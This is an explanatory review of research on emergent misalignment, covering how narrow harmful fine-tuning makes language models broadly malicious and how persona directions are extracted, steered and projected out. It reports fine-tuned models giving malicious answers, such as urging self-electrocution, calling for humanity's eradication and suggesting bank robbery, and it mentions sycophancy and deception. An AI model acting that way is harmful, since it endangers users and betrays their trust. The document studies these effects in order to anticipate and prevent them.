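# Are behaviour-relevant directions already present in language models before fine-tuning?

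## Base models, fine-tuning and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a chosen dataset. Emergent misalignment is a side effect of fine-tuning on a narrow, harmful dataset, in which the model also behaves harmfully on subjects the dataset didn't cover. Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it told users to electrocute themselves and called for the eradication of humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026).

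It is puzzling that fine-tuning on the code changed more than how well the model writes code. One possible explanation is that the model already represented malicious or reckless characters in its internal activity before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning strengthened this representation. Testing this explanation requires some knowledge of how researchers count misaligned answers, how developers train language models, and what it means to look for a trait inside a network.

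### The insecure-code experiment

In each training example, a user asks for help with a Python task and the answer contains a vulnerability. Typical flaws are SQL injection, where an attacker slips database commands into an input field, and file permissions that are far too loose. As Drake and Eberstadt (2026) point out in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, the code has no comments disclosing the flaw, so the examples contain no explicit statement of harmful intent.

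Betley's team also built two control datasets, which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe in *Conditional misalignment*. One answers the same requests with secure code. The other keeps the insecure answers but changes the requests, so that the user asks for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset made the model broadly misaligned. The educational control is more informative because it differs from the original insecure dataset only in the apparent reason for writing the flawed code. Betley's team proposed that the educational requests make it possible to explain the assistant's behaviour without assuming malice.

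*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) finds that the educational models write insecure code about as often as models trained on the original data, so they learned the narrow skill without most of the broad misalignment. The educational framing removes most of the effect under ordinary questioning, but in some models a cue from the training data brings part of it back. When Dubiński and colleagues worded the test questions to resemble the educational training prompts, GPT-4.1 models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while GPT-4o models stayed at 0.3%.

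The headline figure for GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code is 20% misaligned answers on eight selected questions. The figure is 6% on a wider set of 48 questions fixed in advance, as Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Later work has found that insecure code is a fairly unreliable trigger for misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the GPT-4o experiment on the eight questions and got 7.5% misaligned answers, compared with 0.2% after training on secure code. They then trained 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned on both random seeds.

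Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, generated datasets of wrong answers in fields including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and every one made GPT-4o more misaligned than insecure code did. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives an example from a model trained on wrong car-repair advice. When a user who needs money quickly asks for ten ideas, the model lists robbing a bank first. Researchers call a dataset studied for such effects an inducer. Many of the experiments on open models use three inducers from Turner and colleagues, which contain bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports.

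Surface features of the fine-tuning data also affect misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content, and misalignment was 52.5% lower on average when the data was written as code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first found that a few dozen good examples realigned a misaligned model and kept it aligned through a second round of bad data. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again.

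### Counting misaligned answers

Betley's team put free-form questions to the model, sampled many answers to each and used a second language model, again GPT-4o, as a judge. The judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 on alignment, which is how well it fits human values, and on coherence, which is whether it makes sense as a reply. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above about 50. The judge prompts, which Dubiński and colleagues reprint, define the two scores separately, so a wrong or mean-spirited answer can still score 100 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish, and many studies also discard replies that consist of irrelevant code.

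Papers divide the number of coherent, misaligned answers by different totals to get the misalignment rate. Betley's team used the number of coherent answers. Drake and Eberstadt use the number of all answers, which lowers the rate whenever some of the fine-tuned model's answers are incoherent. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, reports figures for a model trained on unusual aesthetic preferences. The model answered eight questions 150 times each, and the judge found 918 of the 1,200 answers coherent and 54 of those misaligned. The misalignment rate is 5.88% with the first method and 4.5% with the second.

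The choice of questions has a larger effect. In Schreiber and Goldstein's replication, the mean alignment score on a question offering the model one wish was 65.9 after fine-tuning on insecure code and 98.0 after secure code. On a question from a user who has had enough of their husband, the scores were 91.4 and 93.5. The same model would therefore show a higher rate of misalignment on a set with more questions like the first and fewer like the second. The choice of questions probably accounts for much of the gap between 20% and 6%, since Betley's team chose the eight questions after seeing that they produced interesting behaviour.

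Studies also use different judges. Wang and colleagues use 44 questions and a stricter grader, which flags malicious intent and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, but not a mere wish for more power. Nadaf replaced GPT-4o with an open model as the judge and found that it gave only about ten distinct alignment scores. With so few scores, a cutoff of 30 mostly measures how often the judge gave one particular score.

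For these reasons, a rate from one question set is a poor guide to a rate from another, and a fine-tune is best compared with its own control, using the same questions, judge and denominator. Even then, models with equal rates can behave differently. Domingues and colleagues scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and hostility to humans, across eight open models and 13 inducers. Fine-tunes with nearly the same rate on Betley's eight questions differed widely in which behaviours had increased.

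### From pretraining to fine-tuning

A language model begins as a network with random weights. In pretraining, developers train it to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. The result, called a base model, continues whatever text it receives, whether a news report or a villain's monologue, and has no settled role as an assistant.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a typical training sequence. Pretraining comes first, followed by midtraining, a shorter run on more selective data, and then an extension to longer documents. Three main stages of post-training then turn the base model into an instruction-tuned model, which follows requests as an assistant.

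Supervised fine-tuning shows the model example conversations and trains it to reproduce the assistant's side. If *x* is the prompt and *y*₁, *y*₂, … are the tokens of the example answer, training lowers the loss

*L* = −Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁),

which is small when the model gives the example answer a high probability.

Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In 125,000 of the pairs used to train Olmo 3, a model with 32 billion parameters wrote the preferred answer and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected one, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and is rewarded for good ones. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) gives the example of a mathematics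 problem, where the model is rewarded only if its answer is correct.

Any of these stages can change traits that nobody meant to train. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during preference optimisation and stayed high through reinforcement learning.

The insecure-code experiment added another round of supervised fine-tuning to a model that was already instruction-tuned. Most later experiments also started from instruction-tuned models. The literature uses the term "base model" loosely. Li and colleagues, for instance, use it for the model before the harmful fine-tuning, even when that model is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Anything researchers find in such a model was there before the harmful fine-tuning, but it may have come from post-training and be absent from the true base model.

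Fine-tuning also comes in two technical forms. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the network. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Where the model has a weight matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns, LoRA learns a matrix *B* of size *d* × *r* and a matrix *A* of size *r* × *k*, and the model computes with

*W* + (*α*/*r*)*BA*.

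The number *r* is the rank, and *α* sets the strength of the addition. For a square matrix with 5,120 rows, full fine-tuning trains about 26 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 32 trains about 328,000. LoRA needs fewer computing resources, and most experiments on large open models use it.

LoRA and full fine-tuning can give different results on the same data. Drake and Eberstadt used each method to train the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the 6,000 insecure-code examples. On Betley's eight questions, with a local Qwen model as judge, 3.4% of all answers were misaligned after LoRA and 0.3% after full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning can still make other models less aligned. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes OpenAI's fine-tuning service as updating all the weights, and alignment scores fell in both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 after training on insecure code.

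### The residual stream and directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers. For each token the model carries a long list of numbers, a vector, from the bottom of the stack to the top. Each layer reads the vectors and adds its own output to them:

*h*ₗ₊₁ = *h*ₗ + (output of layer *l*).

This running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and token is called an activation. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the model Nadaf studies, the stream is a vector of 5,120 numbers that passes through 48 layers. Every layer adds to the same sum, so information from an early layer remains available to later ones unless something cancels it.

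A direction is another vector *v* of the same width, usually scaled to length one. The dot product *h* · *v* measures how far an activation *h* extends along *v*. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries. In a toy stream of three numbers, if *h* = (2, −1, 3) and *v* = (0.6, 0, 0.8), the dot product is 1.2 + 0 + 2.4 = 3.6. If fine-tuning changes the activation on the same text to (3, −1, 5), the dot product rises to 5.8, so the activation has moved by 2.2 along this direction.

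Any list of 5,120 numbers defines a direction, but almost all such directions are meaningless. A useful direction gives a number that tracks some property of the text or the model's behaviour, such as a score that is high when the answer is malicious and low when it is benign. Researchers find candidates by comparing average activations with and without a trait, which yields persona vectors, or by training a sparse autoencoder to break activations into many simpler components. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) estimates a direction by contrasting aligned and misaligned answers. Comparing whole answers is useful because malice can seldom be traced to a single word.

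### Building or recruiting

Fine-tuning may build the broad behaviour. On this view, which Nadaf calls the accumulation account, the optimiser changes whatever weights help the model write insecure code. Some of those weights also affect unrelated behaviour, so misalignment arises as a by-product that did not exist as a unit before fine-tuning. Alternatively, fine-tuning may recruit a direction the model already had, meaning that it increases the direction's use. A model that has learned to predict text by many kinds of author needs some representation of what kind of author is writing. Flawed code handed over without warning is evidence of a careless or hostile author. A shift in that representation would affect the model's behaviour on every topic, because the model uses the representation whatever the topic.

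Wang and colleagues found an early hint of recruitment in reinforcement learning. Supervised examples contain so much information that a model could in principle copy a bad character from them piece by piece, whereas in reinforcement learning it receives only a score for each answer. Rewarding wrong answers in one field still made OpenAI's o3-mini broadly misaligned, so the team suggested that the training was perhaps "tapping into a representation already present in the model". The argument is indirect because it rests on how little information was needed to produce the behaviour. Some proposals fit neither of the two answers. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), for example, treats the effect as an erosion of safety training.

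Whether a behaviour-relevant direction exists before fine-tuning affects whether developers can anticipate emergent misalignment. If fine-tuning recruits an existing direction, a developer could locate it in advance, check how strongly a proposed dataset pushes along it, and monitor it during training. If fine-tuning creates the behaviour from nothing, the developer has to train the model first and test it afterwards. One use OpenAI hopes for is anticipating the effects of particular datasets.

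Li and colleagues reject the idea that emergent misalignment is a change of persona, but they also predict it from activations recorded before the harmful fine-tuning. Test questions that were closer to the training data in the model's residual stream tended to get more malicious answers after fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73.

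## How a direction is extracted from a model

Researchers use a model's recorded activations to extract one vector, or a few, in the residual stream. Difference of means, contrastive teacher forcing and principal component analysis need only one model, so researchers can run them before any harmful fine-tuning. They can also train a sparse autoencoder before fine-tuning, but they usually choose among its features by model diffing, which compares the model with a fine-tuned copy. They therefore pick a feature already knowing what the fine-tuning did.

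### Difference of means

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, and later papers restate their method with small changes. It starts with a plain-language description of a trait, such as evil. In the automated version that *PERSONA* (2026) describes, a language model uses the description to write contrasting system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation), a set of questions and a scoring guide. One kind of prompt calls for the trait and the other for its opposite. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses five wordings of each kind of prompt and 20 questions that give the model a chance to show the trait.

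The model under study then answers every question under both kinds of prompt. According to *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026), each answer gets the label of the prompt that produced it, and a judge model discards answers that are incoherent or don't fit their label. For instance, if the model refuses to play an evil character, the judge removes that refusal from the evil examples.

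Next, the researcher runs the model over each question together with its surviving answer and records the residual stream at a chosen layer. For an answer of *T* tokens with activations *h*₁, …, *h*_T, the average is

*a* = (1/*T*) Σₜ *h*ₜ.

With *m* answers that show the trait and *n* that show its opposite, the persona vector is the difference between the two group means:

*v* = (1/*m*) Σᵢ *a*ᵢ⁺ − (1/*n*) Σⱼ *a*ⱼ⁻.

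Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers. One evil answer has two tokens, with activations (3, 2) and (5, 4), so its average is (4, 3). A second evil answer averages (6, 5), which makes the evil mean (5, 4). Two harmless answers average (0, 1) and (2, 1), so the harmless mean is (1, 1). The persona vector is (5, 4) − (1, 1) = (4, 3), and dividing by its length of 5 gives the direction (0.8, 0.6). A new answer with an average activation of (3, 1) scores 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.0 along this direction, which is between the scores of the harmless mean (1.4) and the evil mean (6.4).

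The example also shows why the judge matters. If the model had refused one evil prompt and the judge had not removed that refusal, at (2, 1), from the evil group, the evil mean would have been (4, 3) and the vector would have been (3, 2), which is shorter and points in a slightly different direction.

Researchers also have to choose which tokens to average and which layer to use. *Persona Matters* computes one version of the direction from the answer tokens, one from the prompt tokens and one from the last prompt token alone. It uses a layer about halfway through the model, because earlier work found that steering works best at middle layers.

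### Adapting the prompts to base models

A base model isn't trained to follow system prompts, so telling it to be evil may produce nothing useful. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, turned the instructions into text that a base model can continue. They replaced the system prompt with a description of a character, which for the evil trait begins "Alex operates with a chillingly clear intent: to cause harm." The opposite description presents Alex as a natural helper with a strong ethical compass. They replaced the question with an unfinished hypothetical, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside", and the model writes what happens next.

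The rest of the procedure is nearly unchanged. Twenty situations and five pairs of descriptions give 100 continuations for each side of the contrast. The team cut continuations off at 64 tokens because base models don't learn to stop at the end of an answer. They kept those that scored above 50 out of 100 for both the intended persona and coherence, then tested the resulting vectors on 20 other situations with no description of Alex's character.

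The team also tried two other formats for the evil trait. In one, Alex takes part in short dialogues, and in the other the model continues a story after seeing a few example stories. All three formats gave vectors that made the model's text more evil, even when tested on the other formats. But the cosine similarity between any two of the vectors was below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. The direction extracted for evil therefore depends partly on how the researcher prompts the model for evil text.

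### What else a difference of means picks up

The subtraction keeps everything that differs on average between the two groups of answers. According to *AutoLexSteer* (2026), contrasting prompts often also differ in length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and the framing of the task. To extract formality, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs a prompt asking for a professional email summarising quarterly performance with one asking for a text to a friend about how the quarter went. The two outputs will differ in formality, but also in medium, audience and probably length. In the two-number example, if the second number tracked length and the evil answers happened to be longer, the 3 in (4, 3) would reflect only the difference in length.

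Filtering answers with a judge can mix topic into the extracted direction. If a model gives evil financial advice but refuses to give evil medical advice, the evil answers that pass the filter are mostly about money, while the harmless ones cover every topic. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) documents a similar problem in a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. When the model's errors fall mostly in one of these classes, subtracting activations on wrong answers from activations on right ones yields a direction that makes the model favour a label rather than reason better. Using a principal component instead of a difference of means failed in the same way. One proposed remedy is to balance the classes within each group of answers before subtracting, and a persona experiment could balance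 topics in the same way.

The extracted direction also depends somewhat on which model writes the contrasting prompts. In *PERSONA*, vectors for Llama-3-8B scored 9.60 on a personality benchmark when Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the prompts and 8.93 when a much smaller Qwen model wrote them.

The choice of judge seems to change the extracted direction less than it changes the measured effect. When Moskvoretskii's team replaced GPT-4.1-mini with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the vectors for each of four traits had cosine similarities of at least 0.93 with the originals. But the ranking of the three formats used to extract the evil vector changed. The vector from character descriptions raised evil scores most on average with the GPT judge, while the vector from dialogues did so with the DeepSeek judge.

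The method fails when the model cannot produce the trait or refuses to. Very early in pretraining, a model's text is too garbled to pass the coherence filter, so there is nothing to average. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore treat the earliest successful extraction as the latest point at which the direction could have formed. Safety training can also prevent extraction by making a capable model refuse. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) found that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b refused to write any positive examples when the word "evil" appeared in the system prompt. They took a usable vector from a fine-tuned variant instead, but this is weaker evidence about what the original model contained.

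Even when extraction succeeds, the vector may summarise the data poorly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that the separation between the two groups along the line between their means predicts how well the vector steers. Researchers can measure this separation with little compute before running any steering experiment.

### Contrastive teacher forcing

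A vector computed as the difference of means between evil and harmless answers mixes who is speaking with what they say, because the answers contain different words. Nadaf avoids this with teacher forcing, which means feeding the model a given text instead of letting it write its own. This lets Nadaf keep the answer fixed and change only the description of the speaker.

The model first answers a question under a neutral system prompt that asks for a direct and concise reply. It then reads this answer twice. Before the first reading, the system prompt describes "a writer who gives dangerously reckless and harmful guidance", and before the second it describes a cautious and helpful writer. A software check confirms that the answer's tokens are identical in both readings. For an answer *y*, the difference is

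*δ* = *a*(*y* | reckless writer) − *a*(*y* | cautious writer),

where *a* is again the average activation over the answer tokens.

Nadaf did this for 12 questions in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code) at 24 layers, which gave 288 difference vectors per domain. Instead of averaging them, Nadaf took their leading singular vectors. The first is the unit vector *u* that makes

Σᵢ (*δ*ᵢ · *u*)²

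as large as possible, so it is the direction along which the differences are largest overall. The second does the same among all directions perpendicular to the first, and so on.

Singular vectors can preserve variation that an average would cancel. For example, the differences (3, 2) and (3, −2) have a mean of (3, 0). Their singular vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second lies along the coordinate where the two differ. Nadaf kept four singular vectors per domain, which span a four-dimensional subspace of the residual stream. Nadaf then applied the same decomposition to the 16 vectors from all four domains and obtained a shared core of eight dimensions.

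The model writes the answer under a neutral prompt and never has to produce a harmful one, so the method is useful for models that refuse. But the result shows only that the model's activations reflect the description while it reads. Establishing whether that information changes what the model writes requires an intervention.

Even with the answer fixed, the system prompts contain different words and don't match exactly in length, although Nadaf recorded the length gap. Later tokens in a transformer can draw on earlier ones, so some of the measured difference could come from the wording of the descriptions. Describing the writer as reckless may also suggest a particular style.

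To measure the influence of style and topic, Nadaf extracted two comparison cores in the same way. The paired prompts described writing styles for one core, such as formal and casual or terse and florid, and subjects for the other. An earlier version used a single formal–casual pair for all the style prompts, which made the style subspaces look almost the same in every domain. Nadaf replaced it with 12 pairs to match the variety of the persona prompts.

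If the columns of *P* and *S* are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the persona and style cores, their overlap is

(1/8) ‖*P*ᵀ*S*‖²,

where the double bars mean the sum of all squared entries. The overlap is 1 if the cores coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. It was 0.182 for style and 0.097 for topic, compared with about 0.0016 for random subspaces. Most of the persona core therefore lies outside the style core, though the two are clearly related. A different set of style prompts might overlap with it more.

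### Sparse autoencoders and model diffing

The procedures above require the researcher to name a trait in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations. Its encoder computes how strongly each direction is present in an activation, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from those directions.

In the TopK design that Leo Gao and colleagues described in 2024, which Wang and colleagues use, the encoder computes

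*z* = TopK(*W*(*h* − *b*)),

where *h* is the activation, *W* is a learned matrix and *b* is a learned offset. TopK keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then forms

*ĥ* = *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … ,

where each *d*ᵢ is the direction of one feature and *z*ᵢ is how active that feature is. If only features 7 and 12 are active, with strengths 3 and 0.5, the reconstruction is *b* + 3*d*₇ + 0.5*d*₁₂.

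Training reduces the reconstruction error while allowing only *k* features per token:

*L* = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + (1/32)‖*e* − *ê*‖².

Here *e* = *h* − *ĥ* is the part of *h* that the active features fail to reconstruct. The second term trains features that have stopped activating. It uses 512 of them to build *ê*, an estimate of *e*, so that they can become useful again. The autoencoder had 2.1 million features, of which 64 could be active on any token. OpenAI's team trained it on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using about 136 billion tokens of pretraining text.

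The team trained the autoencoder on the base model's activations because they expected the representations that matter for generalisation to form during pretraining. They then applied it to the post-trained GPT-4o and its fine-tuned versions. A direction in the autoencoder's dictionary can't have come from the harmful fine-tuning, or even from post-training, because the autoencoder wasn't trained on activations from those stages. However, the dictionary may lack a direction that later training creates. That direction would end up in the reconstruction error or be spread over several loosely related features.

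Model diffing narrows the 2.1 million features down to a few that matter for a particular behaviour:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on the same evaluation prompts. For each feature, subtract its average activation in the original from its average in the fine-tuned model, and rank the features by the increase.
2. Steer the original model with each of the top-ranked features, to see whether it produces the behaviour. Steer the fine-tuned model the opposite way, to see whether the behaviour fades.
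3. Interpret the features that pass by reading the texts that activate them most.

Wang's team averaged the increases over nine misaligned models and took the top 1,000 features. They steered GPT-4o with each feature at the same strength, kept the 40 that most increased misalignment and then tuned the strength of each separately, after which ten features remained. To interpret these, the researchers and OpenAI's o3 model examined the web pages and chat transcripts on which each feature was most active. They also looked at which words each feature's direction most directly favours in the model's output.

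A feature's activation can increase for reasons unrelated to misalignment. Fine-tuning on thousands of advice answers may strengthen features for a certain answer length or tone, whether the advice is good or bad. Comparison with a model trained on correct answers in the same domain helps rule this out, and Wang's team also trained such models. The evaluation prompts also affect the ranking, because a feature's activation can only increase on prompts that trigger it. Labels based on the most activating texts can mislead too. The tokens with the highest activation often weren't the ones that revealed the concept, so a reader has to infer it from the whole passage.

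Wang and colleagues also point out that their case was fairly easy. They already knew which behaviour to look for and had prompts that brought it out, and the fine-tuning was brief enough that the original autoencoder was still usable. Longer training might require other tools, such as crosscoders, which learn one dictionary shared by two models.

### Principal components of many characters

A researcher can also extract vectors for many characters at once and compare them. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to help draw up 275 roles, including gamer, oracle and ghost. For each role, an instruction-tuned model answered 240 questions under five different system prompts, giving 1,200 answers per role. A judge sorted the answers by whether the model fully played the role, played it while still identifying as an AI, or didn't play it. The team averaged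 the activations separately for full and partial role-play, and kept each average as a role vector if it came from at least ten answers. This left between 377 and 463 role vectors, depending on the model.

Principal component analysis finds the main lines along which a set of vectors varies. If *r*ᵢ is a role vector and *r̄* is the mean of them all, the first principal component is the unit vector *c* that maximises

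Σᵢ ((*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) · *c*)².

Principal component analysis subtracts the mean and then does the same calculation as for the leading singular vector. Subtracting the mean removes whatever all the roles have in common and leaves only their differences. Between 4 and 19 components accounted for 70% of the variation among roles, depending on the model.

The components come without names. Lu's team interpreted them by looking at which roles lay at each end, and the first component appeared to run from fantastical characters to roles resembling the usual assistant. To get a direction with a defined meaning, they computed

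*A* = (mean activation of the default assistant) − (mean of the fully played role vectors).

They call this direction, which is also a difference of means, the Assistant Axis. Its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of all three models they studied. They recommend using it over the first component in other models, where that component might represent something else.

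The list of roles determines which differences the components can capture. A list with many mythical beings and few criminals will produce a prominent component for fantasy, whether or not that distinction matters for the model's safety. Components may also reflect speaking style, since bards and ghosts tend to speak differently from consultants. If the model plays a role poorly, the vector for that role may be distorted or missing, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts don't bring out every role equally well.

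For the base version of Gemma 2 27B, the team recorded the model's activations as it read answers written by the instruction-tuned version, much as in teacher forcing, rather than asking it to play the roles. This allows a comparison between the two models even though the base model can't follow the prompts. But because both models read the same text, some of the similarity between their components may come from the text. The similarity also doesn't show that the base model would produce these characters unprompted.

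### Steering

Steering adds a direction to the residual stream while the model writes, to test whether the direction affects behaviour. The size of the addition needs care, because activations are much longer vectors at some layers than at others, and their length also changes during pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore use

*h* ← *h* + *c* · *μ* · *v*/‖*v*‖,

where *μ* is the average length of the activations at that layer in the model they are steering. The coefficient *c* is then a fraction of a typical activation. In the two-number example, suppose *μ* is 10 and *c* is 0.5. Steering along (0.8, 0.6) adds (4, 3), so an activation of (3, 1) becomes (7, 4) and its score rises from 3.0 to 8.0.

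Zeng and colleagues add a multiple of the persona vector without this scaling, so the same multiplier steers more strongly for a trait with a longer vector. Even scaled coefficients aren't fully comparable between papers, because papers measure typical length on different texts and may steer at one layer or several. Moskvoretskii's team steered a 7-billion-parameter model at one layer with coefficients up to about 0.5. Nadaf steered at three layers, and 98.1% of answers were coherent at a coefficient of 0.30 but only 4.7% at 0.50.

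Too strong an intervention makes the model's answers incoherent, and a judge won't count incoherent answers as misaligned. Wang and colleagues therefore use the highest strength at which no more than 10% of answers are incoherent. This limit makes the test fair to every feature, but it also means that the strength differs between features.

### Projecting out

Projecting out removes whatever part of an activation lies along a direction. For a direction *v* of length one, the operation is

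*h* ← *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*.

The activation (3, 1) scores 3.0 along the direction (0.8, 0.6), so projecting out that direction subtracts 3 × (0.8, 0.6) and leaves (0.6, −0.8), which scores zero. Steering by a negative amount can push the score below zero. For example, subtracting 5 × (0.8, 0.6) from the same activation would bring its score to −2, in a range that the model may rarely use.

For a subspace, researchers collect perpendicular unit vectors as the columns of a matrix *Q* and compute

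*h* ← *h* − *QQ*ᵀ*h*.

With four columns and a stream of 5,120 numbers, this removes four dimensions and leaves the other 5,116 alone.

Nadaf applied the projection both while a model answered questions and throughout its fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, the projection also removes the same component from the gradients passing back to earlier layers, so training can't use the subspace at the layers where the projection is applied. Nadaf switched the projection off before testing the fine-tuned model, to measure what the model had learned without using the subspace at those layers.

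Lu and colleagues use a milder operation, activation capping, which acts only when the score is too low. If the minimum is *τ*, it computes

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(*h* · *v* − *τ*, 0).

With a minimum score of 5, the activation (3, 1) moves to (4.6, 2.2), which scores exactly 5. Activations that already score above 5 don't change.

### Random controls

Any sufficiently large change to a model's activations can alter its answers, so both steering and projecting out need a comparison with a direction unrelated to the behaviour. For steering, the simplest control is a random vector of the same length, added at the same layers. Moskvoretskii's team also used a label-shuffled control. They randomly swapped the labels "evil" and "harmless" on the answers used to compute the persona vector, then recomputed the difference in means. The resulting vector comes from the same text but no longer depends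 on which answers showed the trait.

The real vectors had 3 to 10 times as much effect as either control. For sycophancy, most control vectors made the model less sycophantic, so a comparison with the unsteered model alone would have understated how specific the real vector was. The shuffled control can't rule out style as the cause. If the evil answers were also more informal, shuffling the labels would remove both differences. Separating the two would require a style vector, or evil and harmless answers matched for style.

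The control for projecting out a subspace is to remove a random one with the same number of dimensions at the same layers. This control is limited because a random four-dimensional subspace contains on average only 4/5,120 of an activation's squared length, or less than 0.1%, while the extracted subspace contains considerably more. Removing the extracted subspace could therefore do more damage simply because the model uses it more. A better control would remove an unrelated subspace that contains an equal share of the activation. Nadaf didn't run that control and used only one random subspace, repeating the fine-tuning with three seeds.

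## What it means for a direction to be already present

Every vector of the right width exists in every network, even one with random weights. A claim that a direction was present before fine-tuning is therefore about how the vector relates to text or behaviour, and researchers mean several different relations. Suppose a developer trains an earlier model into a later one, and *v* is a direction associated with some trait. The claims below run roughly from weakest to strongest.

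1. The direction is readable in the earlier model, so the score *h* · *v* is higher on texts that have the property than on texts that lack it. Showing this takes labelled texts that the researcher didn't use to extract *v*.
2. The direction steers the earlier model. Adding a multiple of *v* changes what that model writes, and adding other vectors of the same length doesn't change it in the same way.
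3. The direction transfers, meaning that a *v* extracted from the earlier model steers the later one. The natural comparison is with a direction extracted from the later model itself.
4. The earlier model uses the direction. When it shows the behaviour without any steering, projecting out *v* weakens the behaviour, and projecting out an unrelated direction that carries as much of the activation does not.
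5. Later training works through the direction. Fine-tuning changes the behaviour because activations move along *v*, or because later layers start to respond to *v* differently.

The last claim needs an experiment on training itself. A researcher can fine-tune the model twice on the same data, once normally and once with *v* projected out, and compute

share through *v* = 1 − (change in behaviour with *v* blocked) / (change in behaviour normally).

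If the misalignment rate rises by 20 percentage points in the normal run and by 5 in the blocked run, the share is 0.75. Blocking *v* might damage learning in general, so we should check that the blocked model still learned the narrow task. Training might also cause misalignment in another way when *v* is blocked, so a low share doesn't prove that the normal run didn't rely on *v*.

The order is only rough, because fine-tuning could change a behaviour by making the model use a direction that it previously computed but didn't use for that behaviour.

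### Why reading and steering don't establish use

A made-up model shows how a direction can be readable, steer both models and still play no part in the behaviour. Its residual stream has two numbers, *h*₁ and *h*₂, and the strength of the behaviour is

*b* = max(0, *h*₁ − 10) + *h*₂.

In the earlier model, *h*₁ is 3 on harmful requests and 1 on harmless ones, while *h*₂ is always 0. So *h*₁ separates the two kinds of request perfectly. But it never gets near 10, so *b* is always 0 and projecting out *h*₁ changes nothing. Steering by adding 12 to *h*₁ raises it to 15 or 13, and *b* rises to 5 or 3.

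Suppose that fine-tuning raises *h*₂ to 4. The fine-tuned model then shows the behaviour at strength 4, entirely through *h*₂. Adding 12 to *h*₁ still raises *b* by 5 or 3, so the direction transfers even though fine-tuning never involved it. Steering experiments on real models run the same risk whenever they push activations to values that ordinary text doesn't produce.

There is good evidence that a property can stay readable from a model's activations while the behaviour that usually goes with it changes. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in eight chat models. A linear probe is a direction plus a threshold, fitted to labelled activations. They then applied the probes, unchanged, to 138 versions of the models that they had fine-tuned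 on ordinary data such as general instructions and maths problems. In 84 of the 138, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points.

At the last token of the request, the frozen probes kept between 97% and 113% of their original separation in every fine-tuned model, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Separation at this token therefore did not reveal the change in behaviour. A few tokens later, at the end of the chat template, where the model is about to write its answer, the median separation fell to 38% of its original value in the models that refused less, and to 87% in the others. This is still a correlation, and Cao and colleagues say that their probes measure what information the activations carry, not whether the model uses it.

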